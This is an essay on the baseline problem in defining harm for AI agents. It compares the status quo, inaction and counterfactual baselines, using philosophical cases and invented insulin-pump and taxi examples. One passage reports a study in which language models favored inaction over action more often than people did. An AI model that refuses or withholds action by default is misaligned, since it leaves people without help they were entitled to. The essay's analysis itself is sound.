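# The baseline problem in defining harm for AI actions

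## What harm is measured against

To say that an action harmed someone is to say that it left them worse off than they are in some other state or course of events, called the baseline. In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing damage, the difficulty of choosing a baseline is called the baseline problem. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) uses the phrase for the need to give an AI agent a "default world" to compare the results of its actions with. Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about the same problem long before that, mostly in cases about doctors, drivers and thieves.

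Suppose an AI agent runs a patient's insulin pump, and we want to know whether it has harmed the patient. The hospital scores the patient's well-being out of 100. In this invented example, the score was 70 when the agent took over and is 65 now. If someone had switched the agent off for its latest round of dosing, nobody would have been there to take over, and the score would be 40. If the hospital had never deployed the agent, nurses would have done the dosing by hand, and the score would be 60. At admission, the doctors forecast a score of 68. If the hospital's written protocol had been followed from the start, the score would be 75.

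| Compared with | Name of the baseline | Score there | Verdict on the actual 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How things stood when the agent took over | Status quo | 70 | Harm of 5 |
| Switching the agent off in place of its latest action | Stepwise inaction | 40 | Benefit of 25 |
| Never deploying the agent | Inaction | 60 | Benefit of 5 |
| The forecast made at admission | Expected course | 68 | Harm of 3 |
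| Following the written protocol | Default policy | 75 | Harm of 10 |

The two lawyers can agree on all the facts, including every number in the table, and still argue from different rows, the hospital's lawyer from the second and the family's from the last.

### Better off without it

According to the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely held account of harm, an act harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. (A counterfactual is what would have happened had something been different.) *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) defends the account against five standing objections. *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (Feinberg, 1986) makes it one condition in a longer analysis that also requires fault and the violation of a right. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) quotes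 this condition, which requires the victim's interest to be in a worse state than it would be in "had A not acted as he did". Some writers would drop baselines altogether, but formal work on harm by AI systems mostly starts from the counterfactual comparative account.

The word "without" doesn't specify what would replace the agent's action. Without the agent's latest insulin dose, the patient could get no insulin, a dose guessed by a nurse, or the dose in the protocol.

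Feinberg ran into this problem with a doctor who treats a patient negligently. The patient improves, but less than with proper care. Feinberg holds that the doctor harmed the patient, and most people would probably agree. Yet the patient would be sicker without any treatment, so on the most natural reading of "had A not acted as he did", the doctor did some good. To get the verdict of harm, Feinberg suggests in a footnote that the comparison should perhaps be with how things would be "had A acted as he should have instead of as he did". This is a large change, because the test now replaces the doctor's action instead of just removing it, and choosing the replacement requires a standard of proper care. In the pump case, the revision moves the baseline from 40 to 75, which turns a benefit of 25 into a harm of 10.

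The standard philosophical method for evaluating counterfactuals does not help much in choosing a baseline. It compares the actual world with the most similar possible world in which the act does not happen. If an agent gave 4.0 units of insulin, that world is presumably one in which it gave 3.9, and compared with that, hardly any dose harms anybody. Northcott (2015) gives a neater example in *Harm and Causation*. It seems wrong to say that Socrates came to harm by sipping hemlock rather than guzzling it, but right to say that he came to harm by sipping hemlock rather than wine.

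Northcott concludes that harm is always relative to a contrast between what happened and some alternative. The same event can harm a person relative to one contrast and not another, but once someone specifies the contrast, the question has an objective answer. Klocksiem likewise accepts that the comparisons shift with context, as counterfactuals generally do. If that is right, the rows of the table do not contradict one another, because they use different contrasts. A theory of harm can accept this result, but it creates a problem for whoever writes the agent's objective, which needs a single number.

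### Working out what would have happened

In the table, the 70 is a reading from the patient's chart and the 68 is a recorded forecast. Nobody observed the 40, the 60 or the 75. Researchers calculate numbers like these with a structural causal model, which consists of variables, equations and background noise. The variables include the dose, the last meal, blood sugar and well-being. Each equation gives the value of one variable from its direct causes. The background noise stands for whatever affects the variables from outside the model, such as the patient's sensitivity to insulin this week or an infection that nobody has noticed.

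Computing a counterfactual then takes three steps. The first uses what actually happened to infer what the noise must have been, or how probable each possibility is. The second replaces the equation for the dose with the alternative dose and leaves the other equations alone. The third runs the model forward with the same noise. Keeping the noise the same makes the answer specific to this patient on this day, with this infection, rather than to patients in general.

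Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual comparative account into a formula on this basis. Write *U* for how well off the person is. Then

harm = the average of max(0, *U* in the baseline − *U* in fact),

where the average runs over the values of the noise that fit the evidence. Benefit is the same with the subtraction reversed. When the noise is known exactly, as the pump example pretends, the harm against the protocol is max(0, 75 − 65) = 10, and the harm against switching off is max(0, 40 − 65) = 0.

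Their main example shows why ordinary statistics cannot measure harm. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so counting survivors in a trial cannot distinguish them. The difference appears when each patient's outcome is compared with what would have happened to that patient without treatment. Everyone who dies on treatment 1 would have died anyway, so its harm is zero. If treatment 2 kills patients regardless of whether they would have recovered untreated, half of the 20% it kills would have lived, so its harm is 0.1, or one patient in ten.

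That 0.1 comes from the model. The same patient can't be both treated and untreated in a trial, so the data alone do not determine how many of the patients who died after treatment would have recovered without it.

A causal model, however good, does not determine the baseline either. Richens and colleagues treat the baseline as an input that the user must supply, along with the model and the measure of well-being. They point out that the usual wording suggests a comparison with no action, but people assessing a medicine may want a comparison with a placebo, and people assessing medical negligence may want one with standard clinical practice. In one of their cases, a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 fails to give it, and the patient dies. In another, a bystander with no duty of care also gives no treatment, and the patient dies. The model, the conduct and the outcome are the same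 in both cases, but only the doctor did harm, because the doctor's conduct is implicitly compared with giving treatment 1, while the bystander's is compared with not treating, which is what the bystander did.

### Which conduct, and from when

Anyone who sets up a counterfactual baseline must choose what the agent does instead and the branching point, which is the moment when the imagined course of events departs from the actual one. It is easy to make one of these choices without noticing.

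The imagined conduct can be described as a policy, which is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The hospital's protocol is a policy, and so is "always do nothing". Doing nothing also needs a definition, since even an idle machine can block a doorway. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives one for reinforcement learning agents, which learn to choose actions that earn reward. It assumes a special action, the no-op, that has the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step. The paper aims to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when the agent disrupts its surroundings, and it measures disruption as distance from a baseline.

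Two versions of doing nothing differ only in when they branch from what the agent actually did. In the inaction baseline, the agent takes the no-op at every step from the start. In the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent's earlier actions stand and the no-op replaces only its latest one. For the pump, the first comparison gives 60 and the second gives 40. The 20-point gap arises because the nurses who would have done the dosing have long since moved on to other patients, so a lot now depends on the agent.

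The branching point matters just as much when the imagined conduct is better than doing nothing. The protocol's score of 75 assumes that the doses followed it from the day the agent took over. If the protocol replaced only the latest round of dosing, the score would probably be near 65, because there is a limit to how much one correct dose can help a patient after weeks of mediocre ones. Most of the measured harm of 10 would disappear, even though the earlier doses were just as bad. A comparison with the protocol is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when the protocol starts.

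Inaction can also be defined in more than one way. Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is present and always takes the no-op, but they mention an earlier definition, by Armstrong and Levinstein, in which nobody ever turned the agent on. The two may be equivalent in a small simulated world but could differ greatly in a hospital. If the agent was never turned on, nurses do the dosing. If the pump is attached and the agent does nothing, the staff may think that someone is already handling the dosing. The 60 in the table is for the first case, and the score in the second could be a good deal lower.

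### Why people can leave the baseline unspoken

People often talk about harm without naming a baseline, and others still understand them. According to Northcott, context and norms supply the baseline. Suppose a friend is supposed to water your plants while you are away for two weeks but forgets, and the plants die. They would have lived if either the friend or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the friend harmed you, because you could expect only the friend to water them. Similarly, suppose two people have equally dim vision, one after an accident and the other after an operation that partly cured blindness. Listeners compare the first person's vision with full sight and the second's with blindness, without being told to.

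Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that autonomous systems need a formal definition of harm because, unlike people, they have no informal understanding of it to guide what they do. This is too strong a claim about today's language models, which take instructions in ordinary prose and pick up a lot of context. Some developers rely on that. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh "the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions", gives the example of information that is freely available anyway, and leaves the rest to judgment. Refusing always satisfies the document's short list of absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic also tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, so Claude still has to consider the possible downsides of refusing.

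This works as long as the model fills the gap the way a person would, and some evidence suggests it may not. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compared how language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, usually endorsing inaction over action. The study tested which option the models endorsed, not what they compared it with, and the models were of GPT-4o's generation, well behind current ones. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that a model choosing its own baseline may use inaction in cases where a person would not.

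A numerical objective or constraint that includes harm needs a baseline, because harm can't be calculated without one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a paper on what an AI's behavior reveals about its beliefs, defines the harm of a decision only with respect to a stated baseline decision. A designer who gives the baseline no thought will still end up using one. For example, a programmer who compares the current state with the one saved at start-up, because it was already available, has adopted the status quo baseline without arguing for it. The choice of baseline changes what the agent does only if harm counts for more than an equal amount of benefit, but most people who ask a machine to avoid harm would want it to count for more.

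It also matters who chooses the baseline, and when. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead on the highway. It could alert its driver, Bob, but he would be allowed 10 seconds to respond and the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured, though much less badly than if it had done nothing. Bob says that, if alerted, he could have swerved around the obstacle and avoided injury. In another case, a diagnostic system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses an operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy available, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. More data about the tumor would not settle the dispute, because the family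 and the hospital are using different baselines.

One remedy is to write down the baseline before anyone knows whom it will favor. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that charges a toll for an agent's actions in the outside world. For each intended action, the contract names in advance a safe default, the least committing action that still serves the same intent. This prevents the operator from seeing the toll and then picking whichever default makes the gap between it and the action look smallest, such as the 40 in the insulin pump example.

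## The status quo as the baseline

The easiest baseline to write down in advance is how things stood when the agent started. In the pump example, the hospital and the family can both look up the 70 in the patient's chart, and neither can revise it later to suit their argument. The 40, the 60 and the 75 depend on the causal model, so anyone who doubts the model can doubt them too.

The status quo baseline also fits the ordinary idea of a loss. If a man had two working legs yesterday and has one today, he has lost something, and people can say so without asking what would otherwise have happened. Perry rejects Feinberg's counterfactual condition and puts this idea of loss at the core of the concept of harm. On Perry's view, a person is harmed only if some relevant interest of theirs gets worse over time, though some worsenings may not be harms.

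Perry's main argument adapts a 1927 Wisconsin case in which two separate fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In Perry's version, A's fire burns the house by itself, and on the way it uses up the fuel that a second fire needed to get there. Without A's fire, the second would have reached the house at exactly the same moment. Philosophers call this preemption: one cause brings about a bad outcome that another would otherwise have brought about. The owner is never worse off than if A had lit nothing, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that A did no harm. Perry finds this plainly wrong. Comparing the house before and after the fire gives the right answer, that A did harm. Perry treats compensation as a separate question, for which what would have happened may well matter.

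Counterfactual comparisons can also find harm where there is only a missed benefit. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) borrows a case in which Batman plans to give Robin some golf clubs, but tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had never tried them, but it's odd to say that Robin suffered harm. Perry likewise holds that Feinberg's negligent doctor only failed to provide a benefit, even if the doctor had a duty to provide it. By this reasoning, the family in the pump example can complain about the fall from 70 to 65 but not about the missing 75, which the patient never had.

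Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, uses this idea to define harming. An event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. Other versions of the causal account of harming explain "worse off" differently. Zhou takes no position on what causation is, beyond assuming that it is more than simple counterfactual dependence. The definition needs this assumption because if "the fire caused the loss" meant only "without the fire, there would have been no loss", A's fire would not have caused the loss, and the old problem would return.

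The status quo baseline also simplifies only part of the problem, because the definition includes the word "causes". The chart shows a fall of 5 points, but not whether the pump or an infection caused it. Perry accepts that finding the cause may take counterfactual reasoning. So the hospital can measure the loss without a causal model, but it probably still needs one to decide whether to blame the agent.

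A single score may also be too crude. Perry, following the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, discusses a rescuer who can save someone's life only by breaking their arm. Perry argues that the broken arm is still a harm because a person's interests do not all add up to one overall interest, though saving the life may justify it. A hospital that accepted this would record several readings at the start, so that it would notice failing eyesight even if blood sugar improved.

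### Agents that can find their way back

The simplest way to use the status quo as a baseline is to penalize an AI agent for every difference between the current state and the starting state. This is very restrictive, since almost any useful task changes something. A looser rule lets the agent leave the starting state as long as it can return to it.

An early example, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), trained two policies side by side. The forward policy learned the task, and the reset policy learned to return to the starting state. Before each action by the forward policy, the program estimated how well the reset policy would do afterwards. In the simplest version, where a successful reset earns 1 and a failed reset earns 0, this estimate is the probability of getting back. If the estimate was too low, the program cancelled the action and handed control to the reset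 policy. As the reset policy improved, the agent could safely explore further.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated robot that pushed a puck to a target eventually did as well as one trained in the usual way, with half as many manual resets. All of these experiments were in simulation, though much of the point was to save people from having to reset a robot between attempts. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a trap until it has fallen into that trap or a similar one. The method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

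A reversible effect can still be harmful. A patient whose blood sugar crashes overnight and recovers by morning is back in the starting state, but has had a terrible night. Irreversible effects can also be good, such as a permanent cure, which nobody wants the agent to avoid. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) criticizes penalties for making states harder to reach because they count against every irreversible effect, including the ones people want.

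### What the starting state reveals

Shah and colleagues also give what may be the best reason for an agent to respect the state it finds the world in. By the time someone switches on a household robot, the people living in the house have already arranged it to suit themselves. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) illustrates this with a house of cards. Somebody must have put a lot of work into building it, so a visitor can infer that they would not want it knocked down.

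The method in the 2019 paper makes this inference with a model of how the world works. Suppose Alice lives in the house. For each set of preferences θ that Alice might have, the robot calculates how likely it is that someone with those preferences would have left the house as it is now. It then chooses the θ that maximizes

P(current state | θ) = the sum of P(history | θ) over all histories that end in the current state.

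If Alice has been crossing a room with a vase in the middle and the vase is still intact, she probably cares about vases. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) fits this idea into a general theory of learning from human behavior. It gives the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path. People must have been avoiding the carpet, so a robot should avoid it too.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, alongside an agent that was penalized for any change from the starting state. One world had a toy train that would soon need a new battery, and the robot was told only to go to a door. The change-penalizing agent left the battery alone, and the train ran down. The robot that simulated the past inferred from the running train and a missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run, so it delivered the other battery. It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries,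 which fits the evidence about equally well. In another world, the same robot had no instructions but found two apples in a basket near some apple trees, so it picked more apples.

These robots used the starting state as evidence of what people want, not as a baseline, and people sometimes want it changed. The evidence can also be limited. When a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot learned nothing about vases and broke it, though it spared the vase when it did not know where Alice had started and had to consider every possible starting point. The results also depended on how long the robot assumed Alice had been there. It learned little if the assumed time was too short. If the assumed time was too long, the robot still learned what not to break, but it concluded that someone who had picked only two apples in all that time could not care much about apples.

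The experiments relied on known rules for how the world changes and on features that the researchers chose by hand. A more basic limit is that the method would miss things people want but didn't arrange, such as the oxygen in the air, which is the paper's example. Illness is the reverse case, a state that nobody arranged and nobody wants. The argument supports leaving Alice's furniture alone, but it gives little reason to keep a patient as they were on admission, because people go to the hospital when they want their condition to change.

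### Declines and recoveries

A vase stays as it is unless something disturbs it, but a patient may be getting better or worse before the agent does anything. Unruh, adapting a case from Alastair Norcross, describes a terminally ill patient who is deteriorating fast. A doctor gives a drug that eases the suffering and slows the decline but can't stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patient's wellbeing starts at 70, would have fallen to 30 without the drug, and falls to 50 with it. The status quo baseline counts the drop from 70 to 50 as a harm of 20, even though the doctor seems to have helped.

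Unruh's other case is a patient who is about to recover when the doctor gives a drug that delays the recovery. Suppose the patient's health would have risen from 70 to 90 but stays at 70. The doctor has done no harm under the status quo baseline, though most people would say that the doctor harmed the patient.

Defenders have a good answer to the first case. Unruh distinguishes suffering harm from being harmed by someone, so the patient can have suffered a harm of 20 without the doctor having inflicted it. Zhou's definition gives the same result, because the disease made the patient worse off than before. But a penalty based only on distance from the starting state includes no test of causation, so it penalizes the doctor for the effects of the disease. It can also reward an agent for stopping any process that moves by itself. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the change-penalizing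 agent broke a moving toy train to keep it in place.

The delayed recovery is much harder to explain. Unruh replies that the patient is worse off than before falling ill, and that the drug makes this harm last longer. As a rough measure of severity, Unruh suggests multiplying the loss by its duration, so that a fall from 100 to 50 for ten years counts as 500. This reply explains why the patient is in a harmed state, but not why the doctor is to blame for it. Saying that the drug prolonged the illness means that the illness lasted longer than it would have without the drug, which is a counterfactual comparison. Unruh concedes that if comparisons over time can't explain why the doctor harmed the patient, they are a worse account of harming than of harm. This is a big concession for agent design, because a harm penalty has to respond to what the agent does.

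Perry tentatively suggests that the body has a natural potential to heal, and that a drug which blocks healing damages this potential. That works for a cut finger, but less well for a patient who depends on insulin, whose blood sugar will not correct itself. If nurses were bringing the patient's blood sugar under control and the agent halted their progress, it is hard to see what natural potential the agent damaged. Perry also recognizes that the idea is vague, since one could describe almost any missed improvement as a lost potential.

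Others, including the philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and David Velleman, have suggested that a patient's prospects are part of how well off the patient is. On this view, the drug did make the patient worse off, because the patient's prospects were good before it and worse after it. I think a chart could record prospects, but only as a forecast, and a hospital that compares forecasts is already using something close to an expected-course baseline.

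Matthew Hanser's event-based account avoids the problem by defining suffering harm as undergoing a certain kind of event, rather than being in a certain kind of state, as most accounts do. The event is either losing a basic good or being prevented from receiving one. Health is presumably such a good, so a blocked recovery is a harm even if the patient's score never falls. In *Understanding Harm and its Moral Significance*, Hanser (2019) asks what harm must be if duties not to inflict it, and to prevent it, are to make sense. According to Unruh, Hanser holds that calling someone's condition a harmed one always implies something about how they got into it. Of two patients who both score 65 today, only the one who used to score 80 has lost anything.

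The usual objection to Hanser's account is that going blind is a harm only because blindness is a bad state to be in, so the state still explains the harm. For an agent's designer, the clause about prevention is a more serious difficulty. The hospital can check for a loss by comparing two entries in the chart, but to know that the agent prevented a recovery, it has to know that the patient would otherwise have recovered. Hanser's account gets the case right but lacks the main advantage of the status quo baseline.

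### When the clock starts

Even a purely historical comparison requires a choice of date. Suppose a patient scores 85 in March, falls to 30 in April and recovers to 65 in June. If the agent took over just after the fall, the status quo baseline shows a benefit of 35. If it took over in March, the baseline shows a harm of 20, even if the agent did nothing to cause the fall and gave identical doses from April onward. An operator who could reset the baseline date after each crisis could easily make the agent look good.

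Comparing the patient's score after each dose with the score just before it doesn't solve the problem. If the score goes from 70 to 60, back to 70 and down to 60 again, adding up the falls gives a loss of 20, although the patient is only 10 below the starting score. Similarly, if a painkiller lifts the score from 70 to 80 for one evening and it returns to 70 the next morning, the patient is worse off than in the evening but no worse off than the day before.

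Unruh considers someone who has had a painful condition since birth. Because this person has never been better off, comparing their current state with their state at any earlier date reveals no harm. Unruh therefore combines two tests, so that a person suffers harm if they are in a bad state in itself or if their well-being is lower than it was before. In a later paper, Unruh defends this hybrid account against critics who argue that it misclassifies temporary benefits and fails to count death as a harm. A hospital could settle the question about death for its own purposes by giving death a score of zero, but it would have to choose that number because it can't be measured in a patient.

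## Doing nothing as the baseline

If a patient's health was already changing, comparing it with their health at admission mixes up the agent's effects with those of the disease. Comparing it with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing separates the two, because the disease is present in both cases. Immerman bases a theory of harm on this comparison in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*. Under the worse-than-nothing account, an action harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them.

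The usual counterfactual comparative account compares the action with what the agent would have done instead, which may be even worse. In a case from Norcross, Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher in a rage. He has been to anger management, and without it he would have dismembered the philosopher. The usual account implies that the choking did no harm. Immerman's account implies that it did, since the philosopher would have been better off left alone. Immerman's account also avoids the opposite mistake. If you cheer up a sad friend with kind words when you would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have been even better for her, the usual account implies that your words harmed her.

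The choice of baseline matters for AI agents because an agent that plans usually has another plan it would carry out instead. On the usual account, which compares an action with what the agent would otherwise have done, an agent that destroys a database has harmed nobody if it would otherwise have destroyed that database and another one.

The worse-than-nothing account also distinguishes harming someone from failing to help them. In the philosopher Ben Bradley's original version of the golf-clubs case, the Joker persuades Batman to keep the clubs he bought for Robin. Under a bare counterfactual test, keeping the clubs counts as harm, though most people would call it a failure to benefit Robin. On the worse-than-nothing account, the harm is zero because Robin would also have had no new clubs if Batman had done nothing to him.

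Some defenders of the usual account reply that keeping the clubs is not an action. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, answers with a variant in which Batman gives the clubs to the Joker. Giving them away is certainly an action, but it still leaves Robin no worse off than if Batman had done nothing to him.

Immerman also wants the baseline to be free of moral judgments. Suppose an angry dog is about to attack a toddler, and the parent can stop it only by throwing a rock, which injures the dog. The parent did the right thing and still harmed the dog. If the baseline were proper conduct, the throw would not count as harm, because it was itself proper conduct.

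### The clerk who keeps the clubs

Richens and colleagues modify the golf clubs example so that Alice is a clerk in a golf shop who fails to give Bob clubs he has already paid for. If having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob and not having them is worth 0, the harm is 1 when the baseline is that Alice hands them over, and 0 when the baseline is that she doesn't. Richens and colleagues choose the first baseline because Alice has an obligation to Bob. The worse-than-nothing account seems to require the second, which implies that Alice doesn't harm Bob, and few people in Bob's position would accept that.

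One way to keep the inaction baseline is to move the branching point back. If the shop had done nothing since Bob walked in, he would still have his money. Suppose he paid $200 for clubs that were worth $300 to him. If we measure from before the payment, the shop harmed him by $200. That is a better answer than zero, but it leaves out the $100 he stood to gain, and it attributes the harm to the shop as a whole rather than to Alice, who may have started work that morning. Immerman's account doesn't allow this move when the question is about Alice's refusal alone, because "doing nothing" then covers only the period in which she refuses.

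Immerman would probably treat Alice's case like that of a neglectful pet owner. If Bob adopts a dog and then ignores it, Immerman's account implies that Bob did not harm it. Immerman accepts this and says neglect can still be terribly wrong, partly because the owner took on an obligation. The position is consistent, but it means that an instruction to avoid harm would not require a robot clerk to hand over the clubs.

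In *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, Klocksiem (2022) keeps the bare counterfactual test but separates whether harm exists from who is responsible for it. To do harm, an agent must make a significant causal contribution to it or fail in a moral obligation to prevent it. Robin suffers a harm when Batman keeps the clubs, but Batman does not do harm to Robin, because his role was passive and he owed Robin nothing. Alice did owe Bob the clubs, so this view should count her as doing harm, which is an advantage over Immerman's.

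In *Doing Harm* (2023), Carlson, Johansson and Risberg reply that the view still implies that Batman's decision harms Robin, which is what critics objected to. They also argue that nobody can do something that is a harm to Robin without doing harm to Robin, just as nobody can perform a kick without kicking.

Their next objection starts from the fact that Batman caused his own decision. To clear him, Klocksiem has to say that the decision was harmful only because of something it led to. The only good candidate is an absence, such as Robin's not being as happy as he would have been. But if absences can be harms, people suffer them constantly. For example, somebody who receives $50 also suffers the harm of not receiving $1,000.

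Carlson and colleagues then imagine that Batman has two sets of clubs, one very good and one even better. He gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the better one. Klocksiem's view implies that Batman harms Robin by giving him the very good set, though he would not have harmed him by keeping both. This is hard to defend, and the inaction baseline avoids it because very good clubs are better than none. But these objections don't refute Klocksiem's idea that an obligation can turn an omission into a harm, and we seem to need that idea to account for Alice's case.

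### Three ways for a machine to do nothing

As with the insulin pump, "doing nothing" can mean that the AI was never deployed, that it has taken only no-ops since the start, or that it takes a no-op now. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low impact artificial intelligences* uses the first as its baseline.

All three give different answers in this invented case. Maya books a driverless taxi to the airport. On the highway, the taxi brakes hard for a fallen branch. Maya bruises her shoulder but catches her flight, and her well-being at the end of the day is 70 out of 100.

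| Meaning of "doing nothing" | What would have happened to Maya | Score | Verdict on the actual 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever deployed the taxi | She takes the train and arrives unhurt | 75 | Harm of 5 |
| No-ops since the start | She waits for a taxi that never leaves the depot, and misses her flight | 50 | Benefit of 20 |
| No-op now | The taxi hits the branch at full speed | 20 | Benefit of 50 |

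In the last row, the taxi gets credit for saving Maya from a danger that it drove her into.

In Immerman's golf clubs example, whether there is harm similarly depends on the period we consider. Suppose Batman gives Robin the clubs and then takes them back. Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing throughout, but Batman harmed him if we consider only the last act. Immerman regards this conflict as a strength, because people's intuitions about the case conflict too. An agent's objective has to be consistent, so its designer has to choose which period to evaluate.

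Immerman credits several older writers with similar ideas, including Bennett, Donagan, Kagan and Howard-Snyder. Much of their work is about a slightly different question, how doing harm differs from merely allowing it. In the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Frances Howard-Snyder reviewed the answers. One is that an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent been absent. For a machine, this is close to asking what would have happened if nobody had deployed it.

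A later version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample from Shelly Kagan. A king's younger brother squanders his inheritance and begs for food. The king refuses, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. The test therefore implies that the king killed his brother, when he only let him die.

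This objection is weaker when applied to machines. Nobody chose to create the king instead of his brother, but a hospital does choose to deploy an agent instead of its nurses. If the agent does worse than the nurses would have, the patients have a fair complaint, even if the agent's only fault is that it took the nurses' place.

Howard-Snyder's own counterexample is harder to answer. Franz, a Gestapo officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The test implies that Franz merely allowed the death. Immerman's account has the same difficulty with a gangster who kills a politician whom a rival would otherwise have killed. Immerman doubts that competing accounts do any better, and suggests that where several people are involved, we can also ask what would have happened if none of them had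 done anything. That works for two killers who act as a team, although Immerman leaves open how to divide the harm between them. It is less clear that this helps with Franz, because Hans didn't do anything. An AI company whose agent does damage could likewise say that a competitor's agent would have done the same damage anyway.

### When the agent is already in control

Everything acts on its surroundings a little. Two people in a room, for example, use up each other's oxygen. Immerman therefore offers two readings of "doing nothing to someone": doing virtually nothing to them, or neither harming nor benefiting them. Immerman doesn't choose between them, but a programmer can't use the second, because it requires a definition of harm, which the baseline is supposed to help provide.

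Treating "doing nothing" as a no-op, where the agent is switched off for one step, works for an agent that starts from rest but is much less clear for one that is steering a car. The no-op could mean that the steering motor applies no force, that the wheel stays at its last angle, or that a backup system stops the car. The engineers who built the car decide which of these happens. Suppose two cars hit a cyclist. With the agent switched off, one car's backup system would have stopped it in time, while the other car would have drifted into the cyclist anyway. With a no-op as the baseline, only the car with the backup system did harm.

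Alan Donagan's test compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had left nature alone. Howard-Snyder suggests that this may mean imagining the agent asleep or in a trance, and objects that staying still can be a way of acting. In one example, a small earthquake leaves a woman sitting on a child's chest. She stays there, and the child suffocates. She would have stayed there in a trance too, so Donagan's test implies that she merely allowed the death. The same problem arises when a robot arm comes to rest on a worker's hand. If the baseline is the no-op, the arm stays where it is, so keeping it there counts as harmless.

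Jonathan Bennett's test separates bringing about an outcome from allowing it, without having to define "nothing". An agent brought about an outcome if most of the ways the agent could have behaved would not have led to it; otherwise, the agent allowed it. If you pour salt on a slug, you kill it, because most of the other things you could have done would have spared it. Leaving a slug in the path of a car counts as letting it die, because most of your alternatives would not have moved it. The test probably gives the wrong answer for a driver who swerves into a barrier at highway speed. Most ways of turning the steering wheel at that speed end in a crash, so the test implies that the driver merely allowed the crash.

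Warren Quinn's example of a train is closer to what an AI agent does when it runs a machine. You are taking a train to save some people from drowning when you see someone tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach your destination. Quinn holds that you kill the person on the track, even though you do nothing, because the train is acting as your agent. A no-op at that moment would also let the train run, so there is no harm relative to the stepwise inaction baseline. If the train is running only because you set out in it, there is harm relative to a baseline in which you never set out. The earlier branching point therefore seems better for an agent in control of a moving machine, though over a long period the comparison also includes everything else that would have gone differently.

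Agents in control also tend to do several things at once. Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that this refutes Immerman's account. In their example, Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. If Alexander had done nothing to Brian, Brian would have avoided the kick and been better off, so the account implies that the singing harmed him. If the kick were softer and the song nice enough to outweigh it, the account would imply that the kick was harmless.

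One repair is to judge everything the agent does to a person together. Johansson and Risberg think this fails to answer the main question, which is whether a particular action harms someone. A designer might not mind, since a harm penalty can apply to an agent's total effect. But then a pump that gives a patient a painful overdose could offset the penalty by also playing very good music.

Another version of the account compares doing only the action in question with doing nothing. Johansson and Risberg object with a case involving two chemicals that cause great pleasure together but great pain separately. Someone who injects both at once has harmed nobody, but this version counts each injection as a harm. Drugs interact, so a medical AI agent could easily face similar cases.

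If doing nothing is the baseline, good advice can count as harm. In an earlier case by Johansson and Risberg, Batman asks Catwoman, a golf expert, which clubs to buy for Robin, and she recommends an excellent set. If she had not answered, Batman would by luck have bought an even better one, so on Immerman's account her advice harmed Robin. Johansson and Risberg offered this as a counterexample, but they now think the verdict is defensible, because Batman was already on course to buy the better clubs. Under this baseline, a language model also does harm whenever its good advice replaces a better choice that the user would have made by luck.

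### When the agent has a duty to act

Suppose a robot lifeguard watches a swimmer drown. The swimmer would also have drowned if the robot had done nothing at that moment, or nothing since the start of the day, so neither comparison shows any harm. If the baseline is instead that nobody deployed the robot, the verdict depends on what the town would have done without it. The robot did harm if the town would have closed the beach or hired a human lifeguard who would have saved the swimmer. It did no harm if the town would have left the beach open and unguarded, because the swimmer would have drowned anyway. This baseline has the strange result that whether the robot did harm can depend on the town's budget.

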